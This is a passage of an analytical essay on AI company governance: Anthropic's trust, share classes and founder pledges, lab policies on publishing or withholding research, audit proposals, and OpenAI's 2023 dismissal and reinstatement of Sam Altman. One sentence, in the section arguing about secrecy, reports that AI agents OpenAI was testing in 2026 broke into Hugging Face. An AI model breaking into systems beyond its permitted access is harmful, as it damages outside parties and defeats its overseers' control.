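In 2023, Anthropic expected the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders to agree on most changes to the trust. But because the trust was an experiment, its original design also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Fried's description fits this arrangement.

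According to Longterm Wiki, an earlier version of the certificate set thresholds for two routes from November 2025, one involving 75% of the founders' voting common stock and the other 85% of all voting power. By October 2026, loops could find only a rule for converting Class T into ordinary stock, which required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. The trust agreement was still private, and loops presumed that it must contain a way to dissolve the trust.

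Anthropic published that agreement less than three weeks later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the filing. Any power to overrule the trustees is therefore most likely to be in the trust agreement rather than the certificate. The older figures of 75% and 85% may no longer apply, because the listing replaced the classes of stock they referred to.

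The new voting shares make the accounts of Fried, loops and Mowshowitz easier to reconcile. If a supermajority of the general vote is necessary, outside investors cannot reach it alone with less than 49.9%, and neither can the founders with a bare majority. Popular AI notes that Class E gives employees a vote on specified protections, so they could supply the missing votes. Mowshowitz's reading is therefore the most plausible.

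| Change | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adjustments to the trust | The trustees, with either the board or the other stockholders |
| Turning the trust's share into ordinary stock | The trustees and supermajorities of several classes, under the certificate in force before the listing |
| Overruling the trustees | The founders and employees, on Mowshowitz's reading |

Delaware law normally gives the holders of a class of shares a separate vote on any amendment to the certificate of incorporation that would weaken that class's special rights. The founders and a friendly board therefore could not delete the trust's right to elect directors on their own while the trustees still control the trust's share, and would have to go through the trust agreement.

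This gives Anthropic's employees an important role in any dispute between the founders and the trust. They might not be neutral, since they work for the founders and many own stock. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff took his side. Employees who disagree with the founders strongly enough to join a rival laboratory also lose their Class E stock.

### When the founders leave

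The founders' share has no fixed end date. It disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their jointly owned company, so five must leave first. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their Anthropic stock and still help direct the controlling vote.

Once the founders' share is gone, the Class A shares carry the entire general vote. The investor with 10% of them has 10% of the vote, and investors can for the first time elect the three general directors without the founders' agreement. But the board is divided into three groups of similar size, and only one group comes up for election each year, for a three-year term. An investor might therefore need three annual meetings to replace all three general directors.

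The trust would still choose the other four directors, and no founder bloc could outvote investors or rally them against the trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. The trust's security would depend on what its agreement does with the failsafe power after the founders leave. If the power passed to a supermajority of Class A shares, outside investors could overrule the trustees, even though the trust would by then be the company's main protection against those investors.

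The trust could also lose its share to someone else, which Anthropic planned for in the filing. KSL reported that even if a new holder had no obligation to benefit humanity, directors would still have to follow the provisions relating to Anthropic's public benefit purpose. However, the new holder would choose most of the board, and those directors would have the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. That duty lets a board favour profit after considering the alternatives, so most of the protection would be lost.

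### The pledges of stock and wealth

Anthropic's commitments to give money away do not depend on the trust. The company has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of its stock, into its Public Benefit Fund. At the 20 November closing price of $88.91, the shares were worth about $75 billion, less than half the value of the OpenAI Foundation's assets.

How firmly this commits Anthropic depends on who owns the shares. If a separate charity does, its directors must use them for its charitable purpose, and an attorney general can step in if they do not. If the fund is only an account within the company, a later board might be able to change its plans, and the public would have no property claim to the money. Either way, the shares carry no votes on general matters, so the fund cannot use them to influence how Anthropic develops AI.

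Each co-founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the same share price, a founder's 240 million Class A shares were worth about $21 billion, so the seven pledges total roughly $120 billion and would leave each founder with more than $4 billion.

The founders' pledges are probably hard to enforce. US courts sometimes hold donors to a promise made to a particular charity, especially if the charity has relied on it, for instance by starting a building. A general promise to give wealth away gives no particular charity reason to expect the money. Unless a founder has signed an agreement with a recipient, they would mainly face embarrassment for keeping the money. A founder cannot take back shares already given to a charity.

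Two charities have signed irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote their Anthropic shares, according to Rijo. Giving away shares under the pledge reduces the founders' personal interest in a higher share price, but it leaves their control of the company almost unchanged.

### Protecting the mission or the founders

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, had seen how needing outside money affects a laboratory. They have made it nearly impossible for investors to take over Anthropic by voting. A hostile bidder could buy every Class A share the founders do not own and still could not elect a director against the wishes of the founders and the trust. At Twitter, by contrast, shareholders could have replaced directors who rejected Elon Musk's offer.

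Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its structure might produce decisions that hurt its business and lower the value of the Class A shares, The Jerusalem Post reported. Buyers may have minded less because founder control has become common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those returns give investors a reason to accept founder control, but they don't show whether it benefits the public.

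Anthropic also faces commercial pressure from sources other than shareholder votes. It has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, according to Zinner. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Zinner found no evidence that suppliers had used their contracts to pressure the company, but Anthropic has to earn enough to meet its commitments regardless of who elects its board.

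The argument against the structure is that it shields the founders from everyone else as well. Four people can decide the general vote. The chief executive and the president are brother and sister, and both sit on the board that is supposed to supervise them. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders can also overrule the trust with enough employee support.

Investors sometimes want more caution than executives do. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Jerusalem Post noted that the company had for years resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Anthropic's founders could likewise reject a shareholder proposal to test its models more thoroughly, even if every outside investor supported it.

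Control is less concentrated at Anthropic than at a company where a single founder holds the votes, as Musk does at SpaceX. No founder can direct the Class F share alone, and the trust can fill a majority of board seats with directors the founders did not pick. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in selecting the first trustees might help preserve the mission but could also cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

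The structure protects Anthropic's mission much better against investors than against the founders. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how likely the founders are to stay cautious when caution hurts the business. Their record is mixed. They left OpenAI and set up the trust voluntarily, but in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally.

### The six-month delay at Anthropic

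Suppose Anthropic's board is considering a six-month delay that would cost investors $10 billion. Its directors may take that loss into account, which OpenAI's directors would have to ignore, but they can still decide that the risk to outsiders matters more. If the trust has filled all the board seats it controls, its four directors can outvote the other three and order the delay. Investors cannot vote those four out, and a lawsuit would probably fail because the directors considered everyone's interests.

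If the four directors voted to release the model, the trustees could not order them to wait. The trustees could remove the directors and elect others, but they would have to find replacements quickly. In 2026 they left one seat empty for more than four months, and a vacancy that long would take up most of the six-month delay. An empty seat could also leave the board split three to three, in which case Dario Amodei would make the decision if the old tie-breaking rule still applied.

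In this case the directors already know about the risk, but in practice executives might release a dangerous model without asking them. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for executives to defer to the board on such a release. Delaware law lets the board make the decision itself if it finds out in time. Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust, make up the board's safety and risk committee and would be the natural people to ask.

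If the founders wanted to release the model after the trust's directors had voted to wait, they could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. The founders would be unlikely to do this over $10 billion, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's value. They would have a far stronger motive if the delay threatened the company's survival, and employees with jobs and stock to lose might well support them.

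## Keeping research secret for the public's benefit

A laboratory can promise that its research will benefit the public without promising to publish it. A charity that invented a vaccine, for example, might give away the doses but keep the method secret because it could also help someone make a weapon. In March 2016 a Wired fact checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. In a draft reply, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would always give away "all the benefits of all of our research" but might not immediately share a dangerous technology.

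A promise of public benefit is harder for outsiders to check than a promise to publish, which they can check fairly easily by seeing whether the paper exists. Keeping the research secret makes the public benefit even harder to check.

Under open publication, a laboratory releases its results to everyone, ideally with enough detail for others to repeat the work. Under delayed or partial release, it waits, or leaves out something important, such as a model's weights. Under non-disclosure by default, it keeps results private unless it decides to publish them. The default matters because publishing takes effort, and under this last policy a harmless result can stay secret just because nobody got round to releasing it.

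### What tax law requires of a research charity

US tax law does not make a research charity publish everything it finds. To qualify for exemption as a scientific organisation, it must do research in the public interest. The Treasury regulation 26 CFR 1.501(c)(3)-1(d)(5) gives three ways of meeting that test, which the IRS quoted in Revenue Ruling 76-296:

- The organisation makes its results, including any patents and formulae, available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis.
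- It does the research for the federal government, a state or a local government.
- It directs the research toward benefiting the public.

In Revenue Ruling 69-526, the IRS gave examples of research directed toward benefiting the public. They include research whose findings are published in a form available to interested readers, and research to find a cure for a disease. The IRS did not mention publication in the second example. A nonprofit studying how to keep AI under human control could argue that its work is like looking for a cure.

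The regulation limits secrecy. An organisation does not qualify as scientific if it keeps control of more than an insubstantial share of the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae from its research and does not make them available to the public. A new training algorithm might well count as a process, but a half-formed theory probably would not. An organisation that does not qualify as scientific might still qualify for exemption on another ground, such as education.

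The reason for withholding results matters too. Quimbee's *Revenue Ruling 76-296* describes a business that paid an exempt organisation for research and wanted some results withheld. The IRS accepted a delay long enough to secure patents. But if the organisation withheld results for the sponsor's other business reasons, the IRS treated the work as taxable, unrelated commercial activity. A charity is therefore in a better position if it withholds a result because it is dangerous than if it does so to please a customer.

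For-profit companies such as Anthropic and Google face no such test, although laws such as California's SB 53 make them publish some safety information.

### How OpenAI's promise to publish shrank

When it launched in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and that it would share any patents with the world. The announcement did not require researchers to publish, and the founders had already discussed exceptions. Three weeks before the launch, Sam Altman proposed to Elon Musk that the bylaws require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

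On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk forwarded his colleagues an email from someone who thought that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, replied that if AI suddenly became much more capable, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed five minutes later, replying "Yup".

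OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to show that Musk had never understood the mission as a promise to open-source AGI. The exchange is good evidence for that, but the main text of the post omits the end of Sutskever's sentence, where he added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". The researchers OpenAI was recruiting could read its public encouragement to publish, but not the private expectation that this would end.

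On an early web page about its mission, when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI wrote that it would "not keep information private for private benefit", but expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. This ruled out private benefit as a motive for secrecy, so an outsider who learned why OpenAI had withheld something could tell whether it had kept its word.

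In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter does not specify who decides what is too dangerous to publish, or how. It gives safety and security as its only reasons for publishing less, and does not cite competition as one.

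### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI first applied the clause in February 2019 to GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It quoted the Charter in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and withheld the full model, its training data and its training code because it worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It did publish a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

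In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions over time and studying the effects of each before deciding on the next.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version released | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Concern about misuse of the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
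| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

The staged release of GPT-2 produced some useful evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports average scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector also caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

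The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, arguing that AI research could only progress sustainably if researchers considered how people might misuse the models they released. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before publishing the research. Journalists can spread alarm about a model, but they are less able than researchers to test whether the alarm is justified.

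In OpenAI's 2026 principles, Altman called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing successive systems so that society can adjust to each. In the principles, OpenAI promises wide access to AI but does not promise to publish research.

### The GPT-4 report

The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, omits the model's size, hardware, training data, training method and the computing power used, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4. OpenAI's early web page had ruled out competition as a reason for secrecy. OpenAI committed itself to independent auditing, and planned to give more details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

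OpenAI could defend keeping research secret under its Charter, which says it must stay at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out, so protecting its lead over competitors would also protect the public. But the same reasoning would justify hiding almost anything a competitor might want, and it leaves no difference between private and public benefit.

OpenAI did not tell GPT-4's users how it had made the model. William Falcon, an AI executive quoted by downes.ca, accepted that a company had every right to keep this private but asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Others suspected that OpenAI did not describe the training data because doing so might have helped copyright owners sue.

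### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with no product to protect, went further than OpenAI. Nate Soares (2018), then its executive director, announced in *2018 update* that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

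MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would let people think clearly about controlling very capable AI. Soares thought it was hard to predict where such concepts would lead, and illustrated this with two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation with upper and lower bounds. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing an idea like that would be safe. Probability theory looked harmless for centuries, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. A comparable discovery by MIRI might help others build dangerous AI before anyone knew how to control it. Since nobody could tell the two kinds apart in advance, Soares favoured long delays before publishing.

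Soares's other reasons had more to do with productivity. Researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences worried them, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Under the new policy they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. Soares also thought that writing up half-finished ideas took a lot of time and helped few people. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were much less useful to others than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later derived from them. These reasons would apply even if none of MIRI's results were dangerous.

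Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less feedback from outside scientists and find it harder to assess potential recruits, and donors would find it harder to judge whether its work deserved their money. MIRI could still recruit at first. Its *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff, and MIRI expected to make six to eight hires by the end of 2019.

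Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought MIRI's policy of keeping research private would be useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. MIRI's leaders later concluded that their research had largely failed and moved the organisation's focus to policy and outreach, as the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* describes. The privacy policy has generated very little data about its consequences. Because most of the work stayed private, outsiders cannot tell whether the ideas were bad, whether critics could have exposed their flaws sooner, or whether secrecy kept anything dangerous from people who would have misused it.

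### What the laboratories publish now

Google DeepMind has also tightened its rules on publishing research, mainly for commercial reasons. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarised a Financial Times investigation based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company now waits six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that DeepMind blocks some papers altogether, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models.

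One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The transformer is the design behind almost all large language models, including OpenAI's. Google researchers published it in 2017, and Google's competitors used it to build products that threatened Google's business. Google DeepMind's new rules do not violate its mission statement, which does not mention publication.

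In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported that other companies were also keeping private some research they might once have shared, which slowed the exchange of ideas. OpenAI has become more open about safety work. In *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, it promised to share safety work it would not otherwise have published, including unfinished ideas. This fits the expectation in its Charter that sharing safety research would become more important.

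In 2026, laboratories also began to publish the results of models that nobody outside could use. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted that one of the mathematical advances reported by OpenAI's competitors came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI did this on the largest scale, posting 722 manuscripts on 6 October with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). By the next day OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

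Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. For ten earlier results, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI also supplied certificates that a program called Lean can check step by step. But outsiders cannot run the unreleased model on problems of their own. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. That implies the model made progress on roughly 9% of them, but only OpenAI knows how it chose the problems.

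Some mathematicians see this as a one-sided exchange, in which AI companies benefit from other people's openness while deciding how much of their own work to share. In June 2026 a group of them issued the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, they complained that AI companies use published research without consent and announce results through press releases instead of peer-reviewed journals.

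### The argument for secrecy

Keeping research secret does the public little good unless three things are true: the result would be dangerous if it became widely known, publishing it would give it to others sooner than they would otherwise get it, and the organisation holding it will use it well.

Some research results are clearly dangerous, such as a method for making a pathogen more contagious, but it is much harder to know which AI results are. OpenAI's chief executive now thinks the company was wrong to be alarmed about GPT-2. That mistake is poor evidence that people should relax about stronger models, because GPT-2 only wrote paragraphs, while the agents that OpenAI was testing in 2026 broke into Hugging Face.

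Soares's version of the claim is harder to test because it concerns what an idea might lead to five or ten years later. Almost any deep result could be dangerous by that standard. The standard would justify keeping most basic science secret, so anyone who relies on it should explain why AI is different.

Publishing research can speed up other people's work, as the transformer paper did. GPT-2 shows that withholding a model may delay others by only a few months. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* recorded that more than five groups had replicated the model by August 2019, and that Nvidia had trained a model over five times as large. Georgetown University's CSET describes an independent researcher who announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

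An organisation can also keep a result secret only if everyone else who has it does the same. If five groups have the result and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing it within a year, the chance that it stays secret for that year is about a third. Secrecy currently lasts longer for the largest models because few organisations can afford to train them.

What a laboratory withholds matters as much as how long it withholds it. Shevlane points out in *Artefacts of Intelligence* that AI researchers build the things they study, and that other people can use those things. A paper is of little use to a spammer, who needs a working model, but a competing laboratory can learn a lot from it. OpenAI withheld the GPT-2 model, which spammers could have used, but disclosed that it was a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and data. If the main danger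 was a race to build larger models, OpenAI should have withheld that information instead of the model.

The argument for secrecy assumes that the holder will use the result well. This is its weakest assumption when the holder is a company that makes money from the secret. The company's managers may sincerely believe that whatever helps a competitor also endangers the public, and nobody outside can correct them. They also have to protect the secret from theft. In Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, companies scored worst on public evidence that they protected model weights.

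MIRI had much less reason to abuse its secrets, but it also had little power to use them. Soares expected to eventually share results with a trustworthy project that was building AI. If a research group never finds such a project, its secrecy keeps results from careful developers as well as careless ones.

### The argument for openness

Advocates of openness expect that outsiders will catch mistakes the holder of the research would miss, that wide access will stop anyone from gaining too much power, and that defenders will benefit from published research at least as much as attackers.

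The case for outside checking is strong when checking is easy and the publication is complete. Anyone with the right training can look for a mistake in a mathematical proof, but it is much harder to find a flaw in GPT-4's training from a report that omits the training method. Publication also does not guarantee useful criticism. Soares complained that people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them, although that could also be a reason to explain their purpose better.

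The claim about power has a serious gap. In 2016 Brockman hoped that if many AI systems had similar abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. But publishing a method does not give everyone the computers needed to use it. A university that reads how to train a model costing billions of dollars still cannot train one, while a rich company or government can. Openness may therefore spread power among a handful of large organisations without giving much of it to the public. (It does help universities and regulators understand what those organisations are doing.)

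Whether defenders gain as much as attackers from published research depends on how quickly the defenders can act. If a researcher publishes a software flaw, the developer can often send every user a fix within days, but nobody can get a vaccine to the whole population that quickly. Altman's 2026 principles mention both kinds of danger, and the two call for different publication rules. Research that helps people repair software is usually a good candidate for publication, ideally after a short delay for the repair, but instructions for making a pathogen are not.

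On balance, the evidence favours publishing by default. A laboratory could still withhold particular results, but it would have to state its reasons and set a date for reconsidering each decision. This would allow long delays for the most dangerous findings. It would also require the laboratory to justify each secret separately, which neither a blanket policy like MIRI's nor a general appeal to competition does.

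### What an outsider can check

Non-disclosure is a policy rather than a legal form, so a nonprofit or a PBC can adopt it alongside its other commitments. This secrecy makes those commitments harder to enforce, because a stockholder or attorney general with the right to sue still needs to find out that something went wrong.

| Commitment | What an outsider can check | What usually stays hidden | Who can see more |
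|---|---|---|---|
| Published mission | The wording, and whether it has changed | How it affects decisions | Staff and directors |
| PBC | The stated public benefit, and the company's report if it becomes public | How directors weighed the benefit against profit | Stockholders, who get the report and can sometimes inspect records |
| Guardian body | Who its members are and which directors they choose | What it knew, and what it asked the company to do | Its members; at OpenAI, also two attorneys general |
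| Non-disclosure by default | That the policy exists, and whatever the organisation releases | The results, and often whether there are any | Staff, and anyone the organisation lets in |

### How a secret programme could prove that it keeps its word

An organisation that keeps research secret can still let a few outsiders examine the work and report on it. The best precedent is GPT-2. OpenAI shared the unreleased full model with four research institutions under a legal agreement and published some of their findings, including an unwelcome one about extremist propaganda. However, OpenAI chose the reviewers itself.

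A reviewer could confirm that the right committee approved each decision to withhold a result, that the recorded reason was danger and not competition, and that nobody in the company was using the withheld result in a product. The reviewer would have more trouble confirming that the secrecy had made the world safer, since that depends on what other people would have done with the result.

An organisation can also prove without a reviewer that it has not altered a document. It can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document, and release the document itself years later. Anyone can then recalculate the code and check that it matches. This would stop a laboratory from rewriting its original reasons for secrecy, but not from leaving out an embarrassing document.

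Another option is to let an outside party decide what to release. In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 65-60*, a nonprofit did research for government agencies, and the agencies cleared over 90% of the material in its reports for public release. An AI laboratory could give a similar power to an outside panel, which would have no commercial reason to keep a harmless result private.

All these methods work better if employees can speak up when the organisation misleads its reviewers. In November 2026, Wilkins reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that Google DeepMind's London staff were increasingly frustrated by contracts that restrict what they can say publicly. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the clauses ban criticism for life. Google says it does not apply the ban to former employees and has changed the contracts of new ones,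 but researchers want it to change the older contracts as well. A company can have good reasons to keep technical secrets, but a ban on criticism also covers complaints that reveal none.

Suppose a company has promised to put safety first, and its board secretly delays a model for six months at a cost of $10 billion. The public sees only a later launch, which could equally mean the model was not ready. If the board instead releases the model at once and hides the risk estimate, the public sees a normal launch. OpenAI's safety committee had requested two delays, and the public learned of them only because the committee's chair testified at Musk's trial.

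An auditor with access to the risk estimate, the planned launch date and the board's minutes could tell these cases apart. It could publish a yearly verdict on whether the company had followed its own rules, without describing the danger in enough detail to help anyone exploit it. The verdict would be worth little if the company could block it or replace the auditor over an unfavourable one. The contract would therefore have to fix the auditor's term and fee in advance, guarantee access to the records, and require the auditor to publish bad findings as well as good ones.

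## Whether the legal form changes what a company does

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and four days later it agreed to take him back. This was the hardest test any AI company's public-benefit structure has faced, because the directors used their strongest power when investors could have lost everything they had put in.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

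OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members when it dismissed Sam Altman. Four voted to remove him: Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two members were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, the chair. Under the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, only the directors could elect or remove directors, so four votes were enough. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but had no vote and learned of the dismissal only moments beforehand.

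The board told the public that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Some became public later. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed writing a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Gioino reported that former directors also testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them.

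Accounts differ on how much safety concerns contributed to Altman's dismissal. Fried and Reiter think the board was motivated at least partly by fears that he was selling products too hastily. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate, blamed a breakdown in trust and concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. The two explanations overlap, because directors who cannot believe their chief executive cannot supervise safety either. But any board may dismiss an executive it distrusts, so if distrust was the only reason, the dismissal was unusual because investors could not replace the directors responsible.

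Two OpenAI investors, Microsoft and Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not include letting the company collapse. One director answered that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

On 19 November the board replaced its interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

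OpenAI's board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### What the board could do and what it could make stick

The directors probably had the legal power to hold out. Neither the investors nor the staff could vote them out, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission. The reply to Kwon would have been very hard to defend in an ordinary corporation, but a nonprofit's directors may sometimes let a business fail for the sake of the nonprofit's purpose.

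That argument works only if the company's failure serves the nonprofit's purpose. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so the same people would have gone on building the same kind of models at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation with no nonprofit above it. The directors controlled OpenAI's name and contracts, but they could not make the staff stay.

Employees also had money at stake, as they had been about to sell shares in a deal led by Thrive that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* argues that AI companies may have guarded against the wrong people by weakening shareholders, when the groups around a private company can threaten its mission more. The events of November 2023 fit this argument well, although the investors and the staff wanted the same thing, which makes their influence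 hard to separate.

Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* calls OpenAI "a Microsoft satellite since 2019". This seems too strong, since OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive with almost no notice to Microsoft. The description better fits the following four days, when Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to leave credible. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) reasonably treats the episode as evidence of both the promise and the limits of nonprofit control.

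The directors also made mistakes that a better-prepared board might avoid. They gave the staff no evidence, had no lasting successor ready, and lost the support of one of the four directors within three days. Other uses of a guardian's power may still succeed. When OpenAI's safety committee later asked for two models to be delayed, nobody pushed back, according to its chair. A delay may meet less resistance because employees keep their jobs, their shares and their chief executive.

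### Fried and Reiter's argument

Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a researcher at Harvard, think the dismissal was an example of a more general danger. Their argument has five steps:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from people who want a return, then let guardians decide how much profit to give up for the mission.
2. Nobody can design good incentives for those guardians, because benefiting humanity is open-ended in a way that making a profit is not.
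3. If the guardians choose their own successors and investors cannot remove them, they answer to nobody but themselves.
4. They may therefore do too little, by giving way to commercial pressure, which is the usual criticism. But they may also do too much, and impose huge losses on investors.
5. Doing too much can backfire, leaving the mission worse off than if the guardians had done nothing.

Fried and Reiter call an outcome that harms investors and damages the mission "double trouble", and they call the risk of it "Ben & Jerry's risk". They do not claim that double trouble will always happen.

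The first two steps describe the companies fairly. The third is slightly overstated for OpenAI, since two attorneys general can take its Foundation to court. Most of the dispute is about the fifth step, for which Fried and Reiter give two examples, OpenAI in 2023 and an ice-cream maker.

### Unilever and Ben & Jerry's

The consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To get the deal, it agreed to an 11-member board on which nine directors would choose their own colleagues and successors. The board had primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

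For two decades, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their disputes private. The board said that its objection in 2008 had stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. Then, on 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in what it called the Occupied Palestinian Territory and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids companies that sell in some areas Israel controls from refusing to sell in others, so the licensee could not withdraw only from the settlements. Unilever wanted to stay in Israel, and the Ben & Jerry's chief executive, against the board's wishes, added to the announcement a promise to stay.

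At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. The licensee, Avi Zinger, sued. In June 2022, when Zinger's contract was about to expire, Unilever settled by giving him ownership of the business and the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's directors had wanted the sales to end.

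The cost to Unilever is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion within days of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results that week and warned that rising commodity prices would squeeze its margins. Gioino gives a loss of $20–26 billion over the following months, a period in which even more else could have moved the price. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, but by then he had also failed to buy a large consumer-health business from GSK and acquired an activist investor on his board. (Fried has disclosed serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

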